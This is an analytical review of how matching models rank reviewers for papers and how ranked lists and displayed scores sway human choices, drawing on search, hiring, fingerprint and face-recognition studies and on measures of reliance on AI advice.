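These figures cover all pairs with different ratings, from 5 against 1 to 5 against 4, and neither paper gives the accuracy for close pairs alone. MERIT corrected 88 pairs that RATE had in the wrong order, and 63 of those had ratings one step apart. But its overall lead is about 10 pairs in nearly 1,000, so it must also have reversed dozens of pairs that RATE had right. Much of the ordering of close pairs still seems to be due to chance.

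Progress is clearer on Stelmakh and colleagues' older dataset. Their main measure, the loss, is 0 for a perfect ordering, 1 for a completely reversed one, and 0.5 when every paper gets the same score. Each mistake counts in proportion to the difference between the two ratings, so placing a 2 above a 5 adds three times as much to the loss as placing a 4 above a 5. The best loss in the original study was 0.24. RATE has reduced it to 0.20 and MERIT to 0.18.

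Both new papers also give an average accuracy across the two datasets, which is 77.4% for RATE in its own paper and 77.8% for MERIT. These averages probably overstate the models' accuracy on close pairs. On the older dataset, the reported accuracy equals one minus the loss for almost every method, to the last digit, and that measure gives wide differences extra weight.

### Where general language models go wrong

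Both teams also asked two general-purpose language models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, to score how well reviewers suited papers. In choices between two reviewers, both models had a slightly lower loss than TPMS (0.27 against 0.29), but they put only 50% and 48% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 66% for TPMS. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models can separate trivial cases but not hard ones. Yang and colleagues similarly find that the models can spot clearly unsuitable reviewers but have trouble ordering reviewers who work on related topics.

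Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The language models had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, so they must often have given two reviewers the same score. A tie adds nothing to the loss in these papers but doesn't count as a correct order. Breaking the ties with a coin toss would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 50% to perhaps 61%. That is still below TPMS, so the conclusion holds, but the gap is much smaller than in the published accuracies.

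Another test by Yang and colleagues supports the conclusion, and ties don't affect it. They asked language models whether a reviewer was suitable, yes or no, and counted reviewers as suitable if their self-rating was 4 or 5. Given a plain request, Qwen3.5-Plus accepted 96% of the suitable reviewers, but only 51% of those it accepted were suitable. The reviewers in LR-Bench all work on something related to the paper, and the model accepted most of them.

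More careful instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 63% to 70%. It had to list the expertise that the paper required and find evidence for it in the reviewer's publications. The published results mainly show that models give general answers when asked a general question about fit. Today's best models are considerably stronger than the ones tested, and asking one to compare two reviewers directly might work better than asking for separate scores.

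### A small gap in score or a small gap in fit

Two candidates can be close in score without being close in fit. In the noise model, the score gap is the gap in fit, δ, plus or minus noise, but a person choosing from the list sees only the score gap.

Suppose the noise in each score, σ, is 0.05 and the right candidate has a true advantage of 0.10. The two scores still land within 0.02 of each other about 8% of the time. If the candidates fit equally well, that happens about 22% of the time. A narrow score gap therefore makes a narrow gap in fit more likely, but the gap in fit could still be wide.

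One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how much the score gap depends on the model. The paper in the example is about speeding up document searches for language models by hashing, which turns documents into short binary codes. One reviewer, rated 5, has worked on hashing, and the other, rated 4, mostly works on document search for language models in general.

| | Reviewer rated 5 | Reviewer rated 4 | Lead of the better reviewer |
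|---|---|---|---|
| RATE's score | 0.7266 | 0.7364 | −0.0098 |
| MERIT's score | 0.7627 | 0.6663 | 0.0964 |

The reviewers and the paper are the same in both rows, so the gap in fit is too. An editor would see a near tie with the wrong reviewer slightly ahead when using RATE, but a clear winner when using MERIT. Yang and colleagues suggest that RATE gave too much weight to the general topic, which both reviewers share, and too little to hashing, the paper's main contribution.

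MERIT also produces near ties. One researcher who works on recommendation systems gave a self-rating of 5 for a broad survey of the field and 4 for a paper on a narrower technique. MERIT scored the survey 0.8556 and the narrower paper 0.8603, reversing the researcher's order. This mistake would do little harm, because a researcher with a self-rating of 4 is already very familiar with the field and can judge a paper's technical quality.

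In other near ties, one candidate may be a poor match. An editor who sees scores of 0.76 and 0.75 may have two good reviewers, or one good reviewer and one who only shares the paper's vocabulary. The editor has to look at their publications to find out.

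## How rank and displayed score shift people's choices

An editor who reads the candidates' publications and then picks the top-ranked reviewer may have followed the model or reached the same choice independently. Suppose the top-ranked reviewer is the best one for 80% of an editor's papers. An editor with perfect judgement who never sees the ranking will pick the top-ranked reviewer 80% of the time. An editor who doesn't read the publications and accepts the model's first choice unless they dislike that person might also pick the top-ranked reviewer 80% of the time.

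### Separating following from agreeing

To tell these two editors apart, an experimenter has to change the ranking while leaving the candidates as they are. Half of the editors see reviewer A above reviewer B, and the other half see the reverse. Editors who judge only on merit will choose A equally often in both groups. If 70% choose A when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the order accounts for the 20-point difference.

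The same method works with scores, which an experimenter can assign at random. An experimenter can also use two equally good candidates. If people then choose the higher-ranked one much more than half the time, the ranking caused the difference.

An effect of rank in such an experiment doesn't prove bad judgement, because higher-ranked candidates are usually better in ordinary use and participants don't know that the list has been altered. The experiments measure how much a ranking influences people's choices, but not how much it should, which depends on how often the ranking is right.

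### Search results in the wrong order

A page of web search results is a candidate list without visible scores. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) gave Cornell University students ten tasks to do with Google, such as finding the home page of Michael Jordan, the statistician. One group saw the results in Google's own order. Hidden software swapped the top two results for a second group and reversed the whole page for a third. None of the students suspected that the results had been altered.

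Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their titles and excerpts looked, and could call two results equal. The table below combines the groups that saw the normal and swapped orders. It shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Which of the top two looked more promising | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
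| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students clicked the first result more often even when the second looked better (bottom row). If order made no difference, the bottom row would look like the top row reversed, with nearly all the clicks on the second result. When the two results tied (middle row), the first got 20 of the 24 clicks.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer article on the same experiment, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) calculated that a position effect this strong would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. They got the same result for the normal and swapped groups. But the calculation treats every click as independent, even though the clicks come from fewer than 22 students, most of whom must have contributed several.

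On reversed pages, the average position of the results students clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so they didn't follow the order blindly. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students examined the degraded pages more closely, but that this didn't fully make up for the bad order. The article adds little independent evidence because largely the same team wrote it.

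A replication in Germany, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found a weaker effect. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski tested 25 students in April 2016 with the same three orders. Google's top-ranked result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% in second place and 50% at the bottom of the page. In a statistical model of all the clicks, a result's relevance mattered considerably more than its position.

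Three features of the replication made it more likely to show an effect of relevance. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information studies, and may have been unusually good at searching. The students rated the relevance of the results themselves, after clicking, so some may have given high ratings to whatever they had chosen. Many of the tasks had one obvious answer, such as the home page of Hamburg's zoo, which makes them more like the easy questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment than the hard ones.

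### Equally qualified job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with candidates chosen to be nearly tied. They had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each of 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and asked 40 people to rate how qualified each applicant seemed. For each job, they kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. They then added names and club memberships that suggested the applicant was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man.

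The 528 participants had four minutes per job to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Some rounds included recommendations supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had set to favour one racial group strongly, moderately or not at all. The moderate versions copied the preferences that real language models had shown in a similar task.

Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. This supports the description of the applicants as equally qualified in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. (The researchers' chart counts a round as favouring White applicants if they made up more than half of the picks, so the 90% is not the share of individual recommendations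 that people accepted.)

The 90% figure is strong evidence that the recommendations changed people's choices, but it doesn't show that people trusted them much. A participant who can't choose between two résumés, and thinks the AI system would pick the better one 51% of the time, should take its pick every time because nothing else favours either applicant. Ties can therefore reveal even a weak influence, but measuring its strength requires putting a better candidate in a worse position, as in the bottom row of the search table.

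The idea of over-reliance is also hard to apply to ties, because no recommendation is wrong if two applicants are equally good. A manager could defend each decision separately. But a model that breaks every tie in favour of one group will shut out the other, and this harm is visible only when someone looks at the decisions together.

### Looking first and longest at the top

A ranking could shift people's choices in at least three ways. They might look at the top-ranked candidate first and longest, leaving too little time for the others. They might examine every candidate properly but see more resemblance in whichever one has the high score. Or they might see the candidates accurately and count the score as further evidence. These effects call for different remedies. For example, extra reading time would help people who neglected the lower-ranked candidates, but not those who give the score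 too much weight.

In the first phase of their study, before altering any results, Joachims and colleagues used eye-tracking to record where 29 students looked. The students generally read from the top down. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They had looked at the second result before 57% of their clicks on the first, so they made the other 43% without comparing the two.

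*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes a common explanation for this habit, which is that people save effort by taking the first result that seems good enough. This explanation fits the clicks made without looking at the second result, but it doesn't explain why students who had seen both still preferred the first.

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim slipped altered candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. Each examiner received 160 fingerprint marks of medium or low quality, each with 10 or 20 candidate prints, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The examiners had to reach a decision on every candidate print, even after finding a match.

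About half of the lists contained the true match. The researchers placed the same match at different positions for different examiners. A miss means the examiner ruled out the true match or called it inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Lists | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 304 | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 304 | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 26.3% |

(The numbers of lists follow from the published percentages and the total of 1,832 matches.)

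Examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it was ranked first than when it was ranked lower. This was reasonable, because the first print was the true match in a quarter of the lists, while any given print lower down was the match less than 2% of the time. But the extra time made little difference to how often they missed the match. They missed 26.2% of matches ranked first and 28.6% of those ranked lower, a difference well within the range of chance.

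Dror and Wertheim do find that in quick comparisons, examiners are less likely to miss a match if it is ranked first. In their statistical model, examiners miss about 29% of matches at one particular comparison time, whatever the match's rank. When they spend a quarter of that time, they miss 39% of matches ranked first and 48% of those ranked lower. When they spend four times as long, the pattern reverses, and they miss 21% of matches ranked first and 15% of those ranked lower.

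This is weaker evidence than a simple comparison of positions, because the researchers chose each match's position but not how long anyone spent on it, and position itself affected the time. Quick looks at the first print may involve different kinds of examiners or marks than quick looks at the fifteenth. In a later experiment with new prints, Dror and Wertheim found no significant effect of position on either time or misses.

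### False identifications at the top of the list

Wrongly declaring a match is more serious than missing one, because it can put an innocent person under suspicion. Examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times in the 55,200 comparisons, mostly with prints at or near the top of the list. Of those errors, 37 came from lists where the examiner had declared more than one match, and Dror and Wertheim think these may have been misclicks. The other 12 also clustered at the top.

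The wrong prints were still in the order that the search software had given them, so those at the top were also the most similar to the mark. A careful examiner who never looked at the ranking would also mistake those prints for matches most often, so this pattern doesn't show that being ranked first made them look like matches.

Dror and Wertheim answer that some of the errors occurred when the true match was lower in the same list. An examiner guided by similarity alone should then have chosen the match. In lists of 20, examiners made this kind of error four times, each time choosing the first or second print instead.

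Their argument has some merit, but an examiner judges each print separately and could accept a close non-match before reaching the true match. There were also very few such errors, and excluding possible misclicks leaves none in the lists of 20.

Another of their experiments is more informative because they shuffled some of the lists, which broke the link between position and similarity. With 10 candidates, false identifications were significantly more common in the shuffled lists, as one would expect if examiners gave the top place too much credit. With 20 candidates, they were less common in the shuffled lists, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The whole experiment produced only 31 false identifications, so the evidence that position causes them is suggestive at best.

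### Seeing more resemblance

A high score might change how a candidate looks to the person judging it. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested this with 149 adults recruited online. Participants saw a surveillance photograph of a robber beside photographs of three men, none of whom was the robber. The men had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from face-search software but actually assigned at random. Participants rated each man's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one man or "none of them".

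| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a face |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People's ratings followed the scores, but their choices did not. The percentages are based on the 110 people who chose a face, and correspond to 38, 35 and 37 people. Another 37 correctly said that none of the men was the robber.

With only 110 choices, each percentage could be off by about 9 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It is less likely to have missed an effect as large as the one on the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, and each person picks the face they rated highest, the face scored 98 should get about 48% of the choices. This calculation ignores ties and treats each person's three ratings as unrelated, but 48% is well above the 34.5% that Stewart and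 Kukucka observed.

One explanation is that the two questions measured different things. Someone unsure whether to rate a face 3 or 4 may settle on 4 after seeing a 98 beside it, since the rating has no consequences. Accusing a man of armed robbery is more serious, so people may have looked at the photographs again. If so, the ratings partly repeat the score, and the score may not have changed how the faces looked to people.

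A second task in the same study produced nearly the opposite pattern. Participants compared another robber with three men, each randomly described as having past convictions for similar crimes, having been in prison at the time of the robbery, or having served in the military. The descriptions had only a marginal effect on the similarity ratings. But a criminal record gives people a reason to suspect someone regardless of his face, and participants chose the man with past convictions 51.2% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the man in prison and 22.6% for the military man.

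Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does. They also point out that the men were White in the task with scores and Black in the task with descriptions, while most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to match, which may have increased the influence of the descriptions.

A more basic problem with the design is that the face with a score of 98 always came first, followed by those with 90 and 84. The higher ratings might therefore come from the order rather than the scores. Random assignment ruled out differences between the faces, but it couldn't separate the effect of order from the effect of score.

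Participants also did very badly on an attention check at the end. They had to say which of six statements about the men were true, and only 21 of the 149 (14%) made fewer than two mistakes, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone who failed, but kept them because so few participants would have remained. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so careful participants might have followed the scores more. It could also explain why the choices were so evenly spread, since people who barely looked would choose roughly at random.

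### A label that moves the threshold

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used a design that avoids the problem of order. They showed 376 volunteers 12 pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person, on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the earlier decision of a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

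The label moved the average answer by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Any answer above 0 counts as "same person" in the table, which leaves out 33 volunteers who got pairs of celebrity faces wrong.

| | No label | Labelled "same person" | Labelled "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged "same" when the faces were the same | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Judged "same" when the faces were different | 19% | 25% | 17% |
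| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Averaged over both kinds of pair, volunteers' accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher when the label was correct than when it was wrong. Each label was wrong half the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. If H is the share of same-person pairs judged "same" and F is the share of different-person pairs judged "same", then:

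d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z(H) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share H of the area to its left. With the label "same person", z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. This makes d′ about 1.25 and c about 0.05, close to the published figures, which use unrounded percentages. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two kinds of pair better, and a higher c means they require more resemblance before answering "same".

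The labels changed c, which measures people's bias toward answering "same person" or "different people", but had no clear effect on d′, which measures how well they tell faces apart. Howard and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier suggestion by the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann that labels draw attention away from the faces. Looking less carefully at the faces should lower d′. The margins of error are wide enough that d′ could have dropped slightly, but distraction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the change in c.

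Howard and colleagues also write that the labels shifted answers by "a full step along the response scale". This sounds larger than 0.39 points, but it refers to the cut-off between "same" and "different". Around the middle of the scale, changing the label had about the same effect as moving that cut-off by one answer, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

### Counting the score as evidence

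A change in threshold doesn't show whether the label altered what people saw. If the label "same person" makes every pair look slightly more alike, more pairs will pass a fixed threshold. The same pairs will pass if the faces look no different but people accept slightly less resemblance because they treat the label as evidence of a match. H and F, and therefore d′ and c, are the same in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

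Varying how much people trust the source of a label can help test whether they deliberately weigh the label as evidence. If they do, they should give less weight to a source they distrust. Before the task, 18% of those asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify a person, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Yet the labels had almost the same effect whether they supposedly came from a human or a computer. This counts somewhat against deliberate weighing, although the shares who said they did trust each source were close, at 53% for humans and 56% for computers.

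In the hiring experiment, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the recommendations' quality and importance affected their choices, which is consistent with weighing evidence. But under some conditions, the recommendations also swayed people who thought them poor or unimportant, so deliberate weighing can't be the whole explanation.

Search users may treat a high rank as evidence of quality. Joachims and colleagues suspect that their students clicked the first result because they trusted Google to put the best one there, and *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* raises the possibility that people read a high rank as a sign of a trustworthy source. That would explain why some students clicked the first result even though they had looked at both top results and had no reason to prefer either.

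The order influenced the fingerprint examiners more than the scores did. In two experiments, Dror and Wertheim widened the range of scores on some lists by raising high scores and lowering low ones. This had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment. For false identifications, they report an effect of the scores in lists of 20 in their text, but the p-value in their table is 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In one of these experiments, though, examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores.

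Experts may still use scores despite this result. Stretching the range is a subtle change, and an examiner who doesn't know how large the gaps normally are is unlikely to notice it. The examiners could also see from the order of the list which print the software ranked highest. A clearer test would keep a print in the same position but give it a high score for some examiners and a low one for others.

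A still more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to tell some participants that the scores were random. People who treat a score as evidence should then stop using it, while people whose perception it has changed might still see the resemblance. Some fingerprint examiners already want laboratories to remove the scores and shuffle the list, which would block all three routes but also discard any accurate information in the ranking.

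## Whether people rely less on the model when cases are hard

An editor who uses a ranking well will follow it when one reviewer scores far above the rest and rely on it less when several score about the same. Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether people do this, because several ways of using the ranking could produce those figures.

### What accuracy leaves open

There are two ways to end up with the right candidate. A person can accept the top-ranked candidate when it is right, or reject it when it is wrong and find the right one. Their accuracy is therefore:

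accuracy = P(top right) × P(accept when right) + P(top wrong) × P(find the right one when wrong)

Call the second probability a and the last one c. The top-ranked article was right on a third of the hard questions, so accuracy on those questions is a/3 + 2c/3. The control group's 46.6% fits many combinations, including these:

| Accepts the top-ranked article when it is right (a) | Finds the right article when the top-ranked one is wrong (c) | Accuracy |
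|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 47% |
| 60% | 40% | 47% |
| 47% | 47% | 47% |

The person in the first row never rejects a correct recommendation and may pick the top-ranked article on up to 87% of the hard questions. The person in the last row could be someone who reads the articles and never looks at the scores. If their mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong articles, they pick the top-ranked one only 33% of the time.

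The equation implies that even if the control group accepted every correct recommendation, they found the right article on at least 20% of the questions where the model was wrong. They therefore agreed with the model on at most 87% of the hard questions, compared with nearly 100% of the easy ones. This drop doesn't show that they relied on the model less, because someone who never looks at the scores would also agree less often with a model that is wrong more often.

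In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students ten logic questions from a law school entrance test, along with an AI's answers, six of which were right. The students accepted 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5%. They would have scored 60% by accepting every AI answer. Compared with that, they lost 22.5 percentage points by rejecting right answers and gained 11 by correcting wrong ones.

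### Two measures of reliance

To measure how much people rely on a model, an experimenter needs to know what they would have answered without it. The usual method is to ask for an answer, show the model's recommendation and ask again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used some version of this method.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe four outcomes that can follow when the first answer and the recommendation differ:

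| First answer | Recommendation | Person keeps their answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Each row gives one measure:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

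Suppose the model is right in 20 of an editor's disagreements with it, and the editor switches to its answer in 15 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. In another 10 disagreements the editor is right but keeps their answer only 4 times, so their relative self-reliance is 0.40, which suggests they switch too readily. Someone who always switches scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, someone who never switches scores the reverse, and someone who switches only when the model is right scores 1 on both.

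The measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the recommendation, because nobody can tell whether the recommendation had any influence. They also leave out cases where the person and the model choose different wrong candidates. With three articles to choose from, two random guessers would do that on 2 questions out of 9.

Kim and colleagues showed the scores from the start, so neither measure can be calculated for their experiment. Asking for a first answer would also have changed the task, because people may defend an answer once they have given it, and an editor who opens a ranked list hasn't chosen anyone yet.

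### Following more when unsure

In another of their studies, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. The two answers differed 206 times. The students switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of the cases where their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of those where it was highest.

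The odds of switching are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Each extra point of confidence multiplied these odds by 0.58 (the odds ratio). A chance of 81.8% corresponds to odds of 4.5. For four more points of confidence, multiplying by 0.58 four times gives odds of 0.51, or a chance of 34%, close to the 35.9% observed.

The sample was small, and the researchers only thought of this analysis after the experiment. Still, it would be surprising if people stuck to their guesses as firmly as to answers they felt sure of.

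Whether switching to the AI's answer helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the student disagree. Cohen and colleagues told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their published percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. A puzzle that both the student and the AI solve never produces a disagreement, so the AI is wrong more often in disagreements than it is overall. Someone who applies a model's overall accuracy to a disagreement will usually overestimate the chance that the model is right.

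Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a trivia tournament for teams of people and AI systems. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to decide between them worked about as well as chance.

### Following more on harder tasks

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The easy photographs were enlarged corners of the hard ones, and the crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. The advice supposedly came from an algorithm or from the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

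weight on advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and changes their guess to 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, people gave advice from either source about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs, or 0.08 after the researchers adjusted for confidence and other factors. The label "algorithm" added roughly another 0.04 on hard photographs in all three experiments, a consistent but small effect.

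*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* also found that people gave advice more weight on difficult tasks than on easy ones. They were less confident in their own estimates on the difficult tasks, but they did not trust the adviser more. This suggests that people rely more on advice when tasks are hard because they doubt their own estimates.

That can be perfectly sensible. If a person and an adviser make independent errors of typical size s and m, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is:

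s² / (s² + m²)

If a person and an adviser make equally large errors, the person should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If a hard photograph doubles the person's errors but not the adviser's, the weight should rise to 0.8. If it doubles both, the weight should stay at 0.5. The advice in Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments was always the true number, so people were right to rely on it more when counting was hard. But a matching model gets worse when candidates are close, so an editor should rely on it more only if their own errors grow by a larger factor than the model's.

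The third experiment included bad advice, which was double the true number. People gave good advice 0.11 more weight than bad advice, but the effect of difficulty on this difference was −0.146. If both numbers come from the same regression, as they seem to, people could tell good advice from bad on easy photographs but not on hard ones. Most people can see that a photograph of 15 people doesn't show 30, but telling 5,000 from 10,000 is harder.

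Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was 80% accurate at every difficulty level. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 ones. The researchers attribute this to longer paths taking more effort to check, while accepting a suggestion takes the same effort in any maze. Participants earned a flat $4, so they lost no money by being wrong.

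In Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley's *Guided By AI* (2024), the AI's suggestions did become less accurate as the task got harder, which makes the study more like matching. Participants searched a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. People accepted suggestions more readily in the hard version, even though fewer were right. Ha and colleagues call this over-reliance, but when only 9% of posts are relevant, even a mediocre suggestion may be more useful than searching alone.

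That defence doesn't work for a result in Suresh, Lao and Liccardi's *Misplaced Trust* (2020). They asked 175 adults to compare large crowds and identify animals that look alike. People followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right.

### Experts who follow too little

Not every study finds that people follow algorithmic advice more when a task is hard. Bogert and colleagues cite one in which difficulty made no difference to people's preference for such advice. They also report that *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. That study was about forecasting geopolitical events, and people may doubt that an algorithm can do this well.

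Unlike most of the participants above, the trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study more often relied on the AI too little than too much. The 23 players were experienced competitors, and the writers designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time.

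People did much worse when one AI system agreed with their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Something similar could happen to an editor who already has a reviewer in mind and finds that name at the top of the model's list.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people sometimes relied on the model too much and sometimes too little. On some tedious questions, a wrong suggestion seemed to lead people to skip the careful reasoning they would otherwise have done. On some questions about long texts, people rejected a correct suggestion because they had already formed a strong opinion on first reading. Comparing reviewers' publications is tedious and involves long texts, so an editor could easily make either mistake.

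### Trust carried over from easy cases

An editor rarely learns whether the second reviewer on the list would have been better, so they have to judge the matching model mainly by the cases where they can recognise a good match themselves. Those are mostly the easy cases.

Suppose an editor uses a matching model to choose reviewers for 100 papers. On 80 of them, one reviewer leads by a wide margin, and the top-ranked reviewer is the best choice 98% of the time. On the other 20, the scores are close, and the top-ranked reviewer is the best choice 40% of the time. The model's overall accuracy is 86%, but an editor who can check it only on the 80 papers with a clear leader will think it is 98% and may expect the same accuracy on the other 20.

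Some evidence suggests that people's trust in a model or adviser depends on how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in three randomised experiments that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that, without feedback, people's reported trust in an adviser depended on how often the adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right.

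People also tend to assume that a system good at one thing is good at others. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Another habit has the opposite effect. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) shows that people judge an AI's performance by how hard a task is for humans, which can lead them to dismiss a useful system after it fails at a task humans find easy. In matching, though, this habit could help, because an editor who struggles to choose between two reviewers would assume that the model is also less reliable in that case, and would usually be right.

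It isn't clear how much either habit affects what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams and then had them bid for the chance to use it. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, not a significant difference. Bids varied more with the number of errors, falling from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. A matching model's errors on close cases are hard to notice, so they may not lower people's trust in it much.

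### Lists that confuse people too

Relying less on the model helps only if the person can do better than the model. In the accuracy equation, c has a larger effect when the model is often wrong, but the resemblance that causes the model's errors may also reduce c.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from software that checks passport applications for fraud. For each applicant, the software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million Australian passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

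| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have been right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraud. Longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones. White and colleagues shuffled the faces in every list, so the officers' mistakes can't have come from following the software's ranking.

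In an older experiment with lists of ten faces, people made errors only 30% of the time. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the passport photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why people so often picked a stranger when the applicant wasn't in the list. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software's ability to find close lookalikes in a very large database.

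Another result fits this explanation. Participants did slightly worse on White applicants (48.1%) than on others (52.3%), although most studies find that people make more errors with faces of another race. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are White, so the software had more faces to choose from when searching for a White applicant's lookalikes.

The examiners' 20-point advantage shows some people can do much better. When the applicant was in the list, the examiners picked the wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to wrongly say the applicant wasn't there. There were only seven examiners, and the study can't show whether their advantage came from training or natural ability. They also had only 18 seconds per list, far less than a real examination takes.

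Fingerprint examiners also make more mistakes when the prints are very similar. Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches*, analysed a proficiency test that included two pairs of close non-matches. Of the fingerprint agencies that reached a decision, 15.9% wrongly declared a match on one pair and 28.1% on the other. In Dror and Wertheim's study, where most comparisons involved less similar prints, examiners wrongly declared a match in fewer than 0.1% of comparisons.

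The best-known mistake of this kind followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. The FBI searched its database for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators, and the software returned 20 candidates. The fourth print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners identified the print from the bag as Mayfield's, and an independent examiner appointed by the court agreed. The authorities held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

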